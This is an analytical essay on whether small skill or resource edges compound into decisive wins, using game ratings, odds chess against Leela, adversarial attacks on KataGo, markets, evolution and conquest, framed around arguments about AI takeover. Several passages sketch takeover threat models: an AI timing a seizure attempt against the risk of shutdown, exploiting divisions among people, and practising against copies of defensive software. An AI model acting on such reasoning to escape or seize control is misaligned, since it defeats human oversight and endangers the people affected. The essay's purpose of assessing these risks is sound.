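If a contest consists of one unrepeatable decision, a 51 per cent chance of winning stays at 51 per cent, and even a side with a 64 per cent chance loses more than a third of the time. Such contests are the sceptics' best case, because many of the examples that make small edges look decisive, including Gwern's Komodo match, depend on repetition.

But an event that happens once can still contain many rounds. A player who wins 55 per cent of the points in a Wimbledon final should win the match about 95 per cent of the time. A war or a struggle for control of a company also involves many decisions. A small edge could decide the result on the only attempt if those decisions are fairly independent and none dominates, but the number of decisions hardly matters if the result depends entirely on whether one secret leaks.

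A side that could not survive defeat also has reason to avoid a contest it would probably win. An AI with a 64 per cent chance of taking control and a 36 per cent chance of permanent shutdown might prefer to wait, depending on its goals and whether its chances were likely to improve. People would have similar reason for caution, because a 64 per cent chance of keeping control would be alarmingly low.

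Repetition can even favour the weaker side if one success is enough. Suppose each attempt by an AI to seize control has a 1 per cent chance of working, and people survive every failure. After 100 independent attempts, by one AI or by many, the chance that at least one has worked is 63 per cent. But if people learned from each failure and improved their defences enough to halve the next attempt's chance of working, the chance that any attempt ever worked would be only about 2 per cent, even in an endless series.

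## What game records show about skill gaps

Game records can supply a measured edge, rather than the assumed one in probability models, because players meet many times under fixed rules and every game has a clear score. In *Measuring skill and chance in games* (2020), the economists Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler used millions of results to compare how much skill matters in twelve games, from chess to Yahtzee. They wanted to help courts decide whether games like poker depend mainly on chance. Their figures also test the fourth step on Gwern's list, that slightly better performance earns only a slightly greater reward. How well this holds varies enormously from game to game.

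### Ratings in twelve games

Every player starts with an Elo rating of zero. After each match, the rating changes by k × (S − E), where S is the player's actual score, E is the score predicted from the ratings, and k controls how fast ratings move. For each game, Duersch and colleagues chose the k that gave the most accurate predictions. If a game is pure chance, past results don't help predict future ones, so the best k is almost zero and the ratings stay close together. If skill matters, the ratings spread out. They therefore measure how much skill matters in a game by the standard deviation of ratings among players with at least 25 matches.

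As a benchmark, they also took 4.25 million tournament chess games and replaced half of the results with random ones.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score against a player one standard deviation weaker | Matches needed for a 75% chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 3 |
| Chess with half the results random | 45 | 56% | 27 |
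| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 89 |
| Poker (two players) | 23 | 53% | 105 |
| Yahtzee (two players) | 21 | 53% | 127 |

The poker ratings are spread about as widely as chess ratings would be if chance decided three out of four games. Each poker match here is a two-player tournament that lasts until one player has all the chips. Even so, a clearly better player needs more than a hundred matches to be fairly sure of getting ahead. The sceptics' fourth step is therefore roughly right for a poker match but wrong for a game of chess. Chess and Go, the usual examples in arguments about AI, are near the top of the table and make skill look more decisive than it is in many other games.

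Chance shrinks a better player's edge. A player who scores 73 per cent at chess would score about 61 per cent if a coin decided half of the games. The table gives only 56 per cent, probably because noisier results call for a smaller k, which keeps ratings closer to zero over the same number of matches. If so, the method overstates how long a good poker player has to wait.

The spread also depends on who plays. The chess games come from a database of tournaments and the Go games from a website open to beginners, so Go's wider spread doesn't prove that skill matters more in Go. More importantly, the figures compare existing players with one another and don't measure how much better someone could play. If everyone on a poker site made the same mistakes, their ratings would be almost equal, and a newcomer who avoided those mistakes could still beat them all.

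Some people make a living from poker by playing a huge number of matches, often several at once, and looking for weak opponents. The average skill gap between two opponents was 1.32 standard deviations in two-player poker, compared with 0.66 in chess. An AI with a small edge might also be able to choose its opponents.

In a follow-up study of online poker, Lambrecht found that players' ratings are closer together in faster formats and at higher stakes. The first result fits the gambler's ruin calculation, because faster formats make players risk more of their chips on each hand. The second may be due more to who chooses to play, since weak players have good reason to avoid expensive tables.

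Draws can also hide a difference in skill. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026) discusses the April 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between programs, which ended 59–41. The losers of the previous six finals scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. All these programs are far stronger than any person, so chess leaves room for skill well above the best human play. But the organisers have to start the games from openings that favour one side, because programs this strong would draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, and the better one would score only slightly higher.

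### Skill against a missing queen

Chess players have long tested skill against resources by giving odds, which means the stronger player removes one or more of their own pieces before the game.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, used it to argue that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. titotal's rating would be about 1100 on the official scale and Stockfish 14's was about 3549, which with equal pieces would give titotal one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half. Without a rook it won almost every time, and titotal needed around fifty games to beat it once. An extra knight was no help at all.

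To win, titotal avoided big mistakes and exchanged pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn), titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30 per cent more. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, the count was 27 to 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

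Resources are also worth more to someone who can use them well. titotal quotes grandmaster Larry Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an International Master (the title below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway.

Stockfish is a poor test of how far skill can go, though, because it chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. When it is a queen down, it scores nearly every line as lost and has little basis for choosing a confusing position over a simple one. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that judges positions with a neural network, first addressed this by setting the program to assume a weaker opponent. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that they then trained separate networks for particular odds, which were much stronger.

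Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two results at three minutes per player plus two seconds a move. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara, with an extra knight, scored 4.5 out of 6 against the older version of Leela. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, scored 2 out of 10 against the new version.

The next table gives results from late 2024 to March 2026.

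| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Opponent's thinking time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 3 min + 2 s a move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 14 out of 16 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 out of 8 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 out of 59 |
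| Rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a leading blitz player | 3 min + 1 s | 14 out of 34 |
| Queen | Players rated over 3000 at fast chess on the site Lichess | 1 min | 363 out of 446 |

Nearly all the figures come from Kaufman, who runs these versions of Leela and so isn't a neutral reporter, but the games are public. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's account of the Benjamin match, and the same discussion includes his figures for Caruana and the one-minute games. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, adds that Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which Leela played without a queen. Nakamura had expected an extra rook to help him much more than it did.

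Thinking time matters about as much as the material handicap. Benjamin had over an hour per game against Leela, which took a second or two per move. He won the match despite a rating some 300 points below Caruana's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that at rook odds, playing ninety-minute games instead of three-minute games is worth about 600 rating points to the human.

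The Jerusalem event is probably the best test at a slow pace, because the players competed for prize money and met at a chess club, which ruled out cheating. With an extra rook, they won five of 31 games and drew eight. Nobody won with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, based on Stockfish's evaluation of the moves, and some players lost with scores above 90. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made one serious mistake, which made the game close. It then usually won through the opponent's smaller mistakes.

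Kaufman concluded that at this pace a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook and about 2600 with an extra knight. If the Elo formula carries over to such games, a player rated 2800 would score around 91 per cent with the rook and 76 per cent with the knight. These are rough estimates from few games, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who may have been better than their ratings. But they suggest that a rook is still too large a handicap to give the best human players when they have time to think.

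An engine can overcome a larger handicap in fast games. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 games after it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed the players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Xiong won the prize. The extra second helped a lot because beating Leela generally took more than 70 moves.

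titotal is right that skill can't make up for every disadvantage. But anyone who had measured a safe margin in early 2024 would have set it much too low. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put Leela without a queen at about 1800 on that site's scale, in games somewhat longer than blitz. By December 2025 Kaufman thought that a person needed to be close to International Master strength to break even with the extra queen in blitz. The faster pace accounts for part of this, but the rules and the handicap were the same, and much of the gain came from training Leela for the task.

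It isn't clear how much of Leela's success comes from exploiting human weaknesses. One participant in the discussion of Nakamura's match thought that Leela wins by playing tricky moves that would fail against other programs. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. titotal's method applies the same reasoning to the side with more material, which should seek even exchanges.

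A person with an extra piece finds it easier to draw than to win. Players in the 2026 challenge noticed that Leela would usually let them repeat moves while it was still far behind. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a far weaker player than Nakamura, replied to Kaufman's post with his own fourteen games at rook odds. He lost nine and drew five, as many draws as Nakamura managed. In the drawn games he posted, he blocked the board with pawns and shuffled his king back and forth, once until move 125. A similar strategy might help people who only need to stay in control, as long as the AI can't get around what they have blocked.

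However, missing pieces are only a crude model of unequal resources, because players can't trade pieces for thinking time and Leela can't earn pieces by working for a third party. Outside chess, titotal expects secrets, new technology and betrayal to favour the more intelligent side, but also notes that an AI caught early might depend on people for its electricity and servers. The odds matches don't help determine whether those advantages would outweigh that dependence.

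### A weak Go player that beat a superhuman one

Go provides a counterexample to Leela's results, which suggest that superior play is robust. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. KataGo's strength depends partly on how many positions it examines before each move. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo examined one position per move, and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo examined 4,096, enough to make it much stronger than any person.

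In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a group that forms a closed loop around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe until it is too late to save it.

The attacker is otherwise bad at Go, and amateurs can beat it. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because KataGo would need a higher rating than the best human players, they would need a higher one than the attacker, and the attacker would need a higher one than KataGo. A rating predicts results well against the usual kinds of opponent, but may be badly wrong about one that looks for a particular weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

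KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training. Against a version from May 2023, the original attacker won only 118 of 2,000 games when KataGo examined one position per move, and none of 400 when it searched more deeply. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it beat the new version too. It still used a loop, but in the published example the loop was in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

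*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes more attempts at defence, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of neural network. Each time, the researchers trained another attacker that won. After KataGo's developer added more such positions to its training in February 2024, the researchers produced an attacker that makes a larger, longer loop. It won 56 per cent of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. This is below the original 97 per cent, so the training had made the attack harder, but by mid-2024 it had not removed the weakness.

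Sceptics of AI risk can take some comfort from this. KataGo's enormous edge in ordinary games did not reveal the fault, and an AI that outperforms people in nearly everything could have similar faults. The weaker side might then win without closing the general gap in skill. Repeated attempts to repair KataGo have failed, which suggests that such faults can survive even when developers know about them.

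But people found this fault through heavy computation and unlimited practice games against an exact copy of the opponent, with no penalty for losing, rather than by playing better Go. Someone who had to beat KataGo in a single game before the attack was known would almost certainly have lost. An AI's developers are in a good position to run such tests, since they have a copy of the system and can hold it fixed. Testing would be much harder for people facing an AI that had escaped and could change itself. An AI could also use the same method against people's defences, by obtaining a copy of the software that guards a bank or a power station and practising against it in private.

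## Small advantages in markets, evolution and conquest

In business, evolution and war, unlike in chess, winners often keep their gains and use them in the next round, so a small advantage can grow. The fifth step on Gwern's list, that slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run, leaves out this growth. Gwern writes that the step seems to assume that there is "no such thing as compound interest". Yudkowsky and Soares go further on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, claiming that small advantages "can compound extremely quickly".

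Suppose two investors start with equal sums, and one earns 8 per cent a year and the other 7. The better investor is about 10 per cent richer than the other after ten years, 59 per cent richer after fifty, and twice as rich after about 75. If the better investor gained as much on the other every trading day as they now do every year, they would be about ten times as rich as the other within a year.

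The starting position matters too. Suppose a newcomer has 1 per cent of all wealth, and everyone else's wealth grows by 7 per cent a year. A newcomer who earns 8 per cent a year needs almost 500 years to match everyone else's combined wealth. One who earns 20 per cent needs 40 years, and one who doubles their money every year needs a little over seven. Gwern writes that an investing edge of 1 per cent a year is worth a billionaire's fortune, but earning 8 per cent instead of 7 adds a billion dollars over fifty years only for someone who starts with about $57 million.

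### Winning by millionths of a second

Few contests have as many rounds as stock trading. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price stay open elsewhere for an instant. The first trader to accept one makes a nearly certain profit, while whoever made the offer tries to withdraw it in time. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so researchers couldn't see who lost these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the failed ones, for the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. There were 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

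Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day on average, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and in half of the races the margin was under 46 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races the message that arrived second won, because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races took up about 0.04 seconds of a share's trading day but accounted for over a fifth of its trading volume.

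A lead of a few microseconds takes the whole prize, so the fourth step on Gwern's list is wrong here. But the advantage shows little sign of compounding. The average prize was about £2. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of races and was the first loser in another 18 per cent. The top six firms together won 82 per cent and lost 85 per cent. Firms outside this group were rarely competitive, but no firm inside it dominated the others. The top firms all buy faster connections and hardware, so each has to keep spending to hold its place.

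The reward for being faster also depends on exchanges processing orders one at a time, in order of arrival. If they collected orders for a fraction of a second and processed each batch together, a lead of ten microseconds would be worth almost nothing. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading immediately by 17 per cent.

People did lose this contest to machines. Traders on exchange floors still handled most transactions in the 1990s, but machines that react within microseconds, faster than any person can, have since displaced them. But the machines were faster rather than better at judgement, and other people own them.

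### How trading edges wear out

Slower investors usually rely on knowing something their rivals don't. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that academics had found to predict share returns. Portfolios based on these variables earned 26 per cent less outside the period originally studied, and 58 per cent less after publication. A strategy that earned 10 per cent a year in the original study would therefore earn about 4.2 per cent after publication. McLean and Pontiff think luck and selective searching in the original studies explain at most 26 percentage points of the fall. They attribute the other 32 to investors who traded on the published research.

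This kind of decay limits how much an advantage can compound. If the 8 per cent investor's extra percentage point halves every five years as rivals catch on, the lead never exceeds about 7.5 per cent, even after centuries.

Secrecy can make an edge last much longer. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that its kind of investing meant being right 50.75 per cent of the time. Someone with that edge has about a 93 per cent chance of being ahead after 10,000 equal and independent bets. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the average return of its Medallion fund at 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018.

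At that rate, $1 million would become about $4 trillion in thirty years. The fund didn't grow like this because the firm limits it to around $10 billion and pays out the profits. Its strategies exploit small mispricings, and much larger trades would move prices enough to eliminate them. Medallion is probably the best example of a tiny edge per decision producing an enormous fortune, but the compounding stopped at a very small fraction of the world's wealth.

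### AI models with real money

Since 2025 several companies have let AI models trade with real money, and most of the models have lost money. In October 2025 Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for 17 days. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22 per cent and DeepSeek's model gained 5 per cent, while the four American models lost between 31 and 63 per cent. Nof1 warned that the early results "may be the result of luck", according to Stocktwits' *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*.

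In the next run, that November, eight models competed in four simultaneous contests based on the shares of American technology companies. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 accounts made a profit and that together they lost about a third of their money. xAI's Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, according to ForkLog (2025), so the other seven models had two profitable accounts out of 28. This is only weak evidence that Grok was better, because all four contests covered the same shares during the same two weeks. Qwen, which had won the first run with 43 trades, made 1,418 trades in one contest of the second run, while Grok made 158.

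AI models also lost money on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, and every model lost between 16 and 31 per cent. On Polymarket, where the models could search for any market, they lost only 1.1 per cent on average over four weeks. Models that did more research did not perform better.

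The largest trial involved 3,505 accounts that customers had funded with real cryptocurrency. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, who work for the platform's operator, report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) that 16 per cent of the accounts made a profit over three weeks and that the median account lost half its value. Each trade cost 2.3 per cent in fees, enough to halve an account after about 15 purchases and resales even if prices never moved. Every account used the same AI model, and 1,544 of them bought the same token within one hour, so their bets were far from independent.

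Barton and colleagues also compared a second group of agents with people, though most of those agents traded pretend money at live prices. Over four days in August 2026, the agents made a profit on 41 per cent of completed trades, while a sample of human customers of the same exchange did so on 50 per cent. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may have favoured good traders.

When several models compete in a trading contest, at least one will often make a profit by chance. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. If each of eight models has a 6 in 32 chance of making a profit, the rate in Alpha Arena's second run, at least one will make one 81 per cent of the time. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a test by Tsinghua University researchers on past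 Chinese share prices, with the companies' identities hidden. Five of the ten models beat the market index, but after the researchers removed gains from favouring certain broad types of share, only one model's stock picking had added to its return, by 0.2 per cent.

These results are evidence against the view that the AI models of 2025 and early 2026 could easily get rich. They are weaker evidence about AI in general, because the real-money contests were short, the models lacked the data and fast execution that professional firms have, and far stronger models have come out since. A more favourable study, *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), claims that AI agents searching the live web can predict stock returns. It draws on about 155,000 predictions, but did not test them through actual trades. The public record may also leave out successes. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data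 science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while".

Markets are also an unusually hard place to have an edge, because a trader has to beat a price that already reflects what the best-informed people, firms and programs know. An AI that couldn't beat the market might still outperform most individual investors at reading accounts or assessing companies.

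### A mutation with a one per cent advantage

Evolution has produced far larger changes than any market from advantages just as small, but most such advantages disappear. Suppose that each carrier of an ordinary gene leaves one copy on average, while each carrier of a new mutation leaves 1.01. If the number of copies varies at random in the simplest way, the first carrier has a 36 per cent chance of leaving none. J. B. S. Haldane worked out the long-run chance of survival in 1927. Call that chance π. The mutation dies out only if the lines of descent from all the first carrier's copies die out, which gives

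1 − π = e^(−1.01π).

The solution is about 0.02, so chance eliminates about 98 of every 100 mutations that are 1 per cent better than their rivals. As in the gambler's ruin, most of the danger comes early, while there are few copies. But the same mutation can recur, and after about 35 separate appearances it is more likely than not that at least one has lasted.

Once the mutation is common, its ratio to the old version grows by about 1 per cent a generation. For the mutation to go from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent, that ratio must rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes roughly 920 generations. How long that is in years depends on the length of a generation, or of whatever else counts as a round.

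| Length of a round | Time for 920 rounds |
|---|---|
| 25 years (a human generation) | 23,000 years |
| 1 year | 920 years |
| 1 trading day | Under 4 years |
| 20 minutes (a fast-growing bacterium) | 13 days |
| 1 second | 15 minutes |

A 1 per cent advantage compounds far faster in bacteria than in people. A round lasts as long as one gain takes to start producing the next, so the speed of computers alone isn't enough to put AI in the bottom row. An AI might be able to use a better program within minutes, but if it needs more chips, it may have to wait years for a factory.

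### Two models of the Neanderthals' extinction

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. In 1989 the anthropologist Ezra Zubrow published a population model in which a mortality difference of only about 2 per cent was enough to drive Neanderthals to extinction in some 30 generations, or about 1,000 years.

But simple compounding can't explain that speed. If one population grows 2 per cent faster than another each generation, the ratio between them changes by a factor of only 1.8 after 30 generations. The result must depend on other features of the model, such as how often it applies the extra deaths and how strongly one population's growth reduces the other's. A small difference in mortality may have been enough, but only under those assumptions.

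Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that modern humans didn't need any advantage to replace the Neanderthals. In their model, Europe has room for a fixed number of small bands. From time to time a random band dies out, and another random band splits and takes its place. Neither species is better at surviving. However, a few modern human bands keep arriving from Africa, and in the simplest version no Neanderthals move the other way. If modern humans die out in Europe, more arrive later, but the Neanderthals can't return once they die out, so modern humans eventually take over.

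In Kolodny and Feldman's model, migration and chance alone lead modern humans to replace Neanderthals, and for a wide range of population sizes and migration rates this happens fast enough to fit the archaeological record. Kolodny and Feldman offered the model as a baseline against which to test other explanations, and they didn't claim that modern humans had no advantage. But the model shows that the Neanderthals' extinction alone is not evidence that modern humans were more intelligent. Modern humans' ability to replace their losses through migration may have mattered more.

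### The conquistadors

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as having used "relatively small advantages in science, technology, and strategic planning" to dominate others, without any difference in brain size or structure. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, two years later.

Cortés took Tenochtitlan with fewer than 1,000 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, including the Tlaxcalans, who were old enemies of the Aztecs. Smallpox had reached the city in 1520 and killed many of its people, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall gives more weight to disease and divisions among indigenous peoples than to Spanish weapons, though he thinks steel swords helped a good deal. The Spaniards' resistance to smallpox was an accident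 of history, unrelated to intelligence.

The alliances are harder to classify. Cortés learned through his interpreters of the existing hatred between the Tlaxcalans and the Aztecs, and he used it well. The Tlaxcalans were also using him, and they probably thought the alliance was in their interest. An AI that started with few resources might likewise gain power by helping one group of people against another. This is a serious possibility, but it depends on people being divided, and it is different from a small lead that compounds.

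Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) adds a case that disease can't explain. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal in the early 1500s with small forces, although people around the Indian Ocean had guns and steel and had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. This case supports Yudkowsky and Soares better than Cortés's does. But Albuquerque failed to take Calicut and Aden, and the Portuguese mostly controlled ports and sea routes rather than large territories inland. Their heavily armed ships also gave them more than a small advantage at sea.

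Spaniards with much the same equipment as Cortés often lost. In 1517 an expedition to Yucatán retreated after losing about half its men. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four reached Mexico, eight years later. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for about three centuries. Estimates of the value of Spanish technology based only on Mexico and Peru will therefore be too high.

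### Luck also compounds

Investors' records are misleading for the same reason. Suppose the 8 per cent and 7 per cent investors hold separate portfolios whose annual returns vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, roughly as stock markets do. After fifty years, the 8 per cent investor is ahead only about 63 per cent of the time. Among 1,000 investors who all have the same expected return of 7 per cent, the richest will typically end up with more than twenty times as much as the median. That gap would be due to luck, but it would look like the result of small advantages in skill that had accumulated over a lifetime.

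One of Gwern's supporting arguments is that success in many careers follows a roughly log-normal distribution, with a few people far ahead of the rest. As he notes, such a distribution arises when several factors multiply together, so a small improvement in each factor can greatly improve the result. But luck multiplies in the same way and produces the same distribution, which weakens the argument because the shape alone doesn't show how much of the success came from ability.

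Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts separated the two in an experiment published in 2006. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The first group's downloads gave a measure of quality that didn't depend on popularity.

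Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, as expected from compounding. It also made the winners harder to predict. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, came 26th of 48 among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. Inequality and unpredictability both increased further when the researchers strengthened the effect of early popularity by ranking the songs on the page by number of downloads.

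The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those in between. Cumulative advantage therefore mostly preserved large differences in quality and often overwhelmed small ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the advantages of AIs will be "anything but small". If they are right, luck is much less likely to save the weaker side, but the case for worrying about AI then rests on the size of its advantages rather than on small ones compounding.

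## Information against computation

Gwern's five steps don't account for the role of information. A better mind draws better conclusions from what it knows, but many contests depend on facts that nobody can learn without observing them.

### What an observation is worth

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected result of deciding after an observation, minus the expected result of deciding without it. Suppose a courier must choose between a bridge and a longer road. The bridge route takes 30 minutes if the bridge is open and 90 if it is closed, because the courier has to turn back, while the road always takes 50. If the bridge is closed on 40 per cent of days, the bridge route takes 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 90 = 54 minutes on average, so the courier should take the road. Nobody who knows only these numbers can average less than 50 minutes, however long they think.

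A courier who phones someone near the bridge can take the bridge when it is open and the road when it isn't. The trip then averages 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 minutes, so the call saves an average of 12 minutes. If the person who answers is right only 80 per cent of the time, it saves about 6. If the road took 100 minutes, the call would save nothing, because the courier would try the bridge whatever the answer.

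Calculation can sometimes replace gathering new information. If a council closes a bridge whenever the river is high, a courier with good rainfall figures might predict the closure without calling to ask. How much an AI could achieve by thinking alone therefore depends on how much of what it needs to know is already implied by the data it has.

### Midway

In the spring of 1942 the US Navy knew that Japan was planning an attack, but not where. According to *The Role of COMINT in the Battle of Midway (SRH-230)*, it could not rely on reconnaissance, prisoners or captured documents to find out, which left only communications intelligence. Decoded Japanese messages called the target "AF". According to the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, some officers took this to mean Samoa, Hawaii or the west coast of the United States, while Joseph Rochefort's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor thought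 it was Midway Island. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, couldn't commit his limited forces on a hunch.

The garrison on Midway therefore sent a false, unencrypted message that its water plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, according to the Department of Defense, the Americans intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water. The trick worked because the Americans would have been very unlikely to see that report if AF had been anywhere else.

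The historian Craig Symonds disputes part of the usual story. In Station HYPO's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025), he says that Rochefort already knew the target and used the trick to help convince Washington. If so, the observation added little to what Rochefort knew but was very useful to the organisation that had to act on his conclusion.

By the end of May the codebreakers had worked out almost the entire Japanese order of battle. Nimitz placed three aircraft carriers about 300 miles north of Midway, and in the battle they sank four Japanese carriers and lost one of their own. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, said that without the codebreakers American forces would have been ["3,000 miles out of place"].

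Midway is good evidence that knowledge can make up for weaker forces, but not as good evidence that information beats computation, because codebreaking is itself a kind of calculation. The Americans gained their advantage by working out the meaning of Japanese signals that anyone with a suitable receiver could pick up. An AI that was better at such inference might also learn secrets from material its rivals could see. But according to an account on the U.S. Navy's history site, "intelligence itself does not win battles", and the AI would still need something like Nimitz's carriers to make use of what it learned.

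### What AlphaStar could see

In StarCraft II, a real-time war game, players see only what is near their own units and must send scouts to find the enemy. DeepMind (2019) announced in January that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa. The match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* gives AlphaStar's average speed as 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its reaction delay as 350 milliseconds. By those figures, AlphaStar was slower than its opponents and must have won by better strategy.

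Many players disagreed. An average can hide short bursts of fast, precise play during battles, when speed matters most, and people's totals include many clicks that do nothing. AlphaStar also received a list of units and their properties. It couldn't see through the fog that hides enemy units, but it could follow every visible unit at once, while a person has to move a camera around the map. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* calls the view that AlphaStar won through superhuman speed and accuracy "mostly correct", though it finds the comparison harder than it looks.

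AlphaStar lost once, with a version that had to move the camera as people do. DeepMind had trained that version for only seven days, so its inexperience may have mattered more than the loss of the wider view. In October, DeepMind (2019) described a later version with a camera and tighter limits on its actions. It reached the game's top league and ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. AlphaStar therefore kept most of its advantage over ordinary players under these restrictions, although outranking them is a lower standard than beating the best professionals.

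An AI that could read every document in a company at once would have a similar advantage over managers who read a few dozen pages a day, even if its judgement were no better than theirs. But it would have this advantage only because somebody had given it the documents, and whoever gave it the documents could take them away.

### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tried to measure how much of good forecasting comes from knowing more. They used forecasts from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership. Each forecast received a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

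Satopää and colleagues explain their three terms with an example in which forecasters estimate the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Bias is consistently forecasting too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecast's variation that varies with the outcome, and noise is the rest. The table adds the average Brier score each forecaster would get.

| Forecaster | Forecast of two heads | Average Brier score |
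|---|---|---|
| Has no information | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Has no information and thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | Always 36% | 0.20 |
| Knows the first toss and mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The last forecaster has as much real information as the second one but does worse than someone who knows nothing, because noise outweighs it.

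Each year, the tournament's organisers named the top 2 per cent of forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams. Thirty days before the answer was known, their average score was 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained people working alone. In the model, less noise accounts for an improvement equal to 23.5 per cent of the untrained group's score, less bias for 15.0 per cent and more information for 8.1 per cent. Information therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the explained improvement. Across the groups that Satopää and colleagues studied, removing all noise would cut the error by about 50 per cent, while removing bias or supplying perfect information would each cut it by about 25 per cent.

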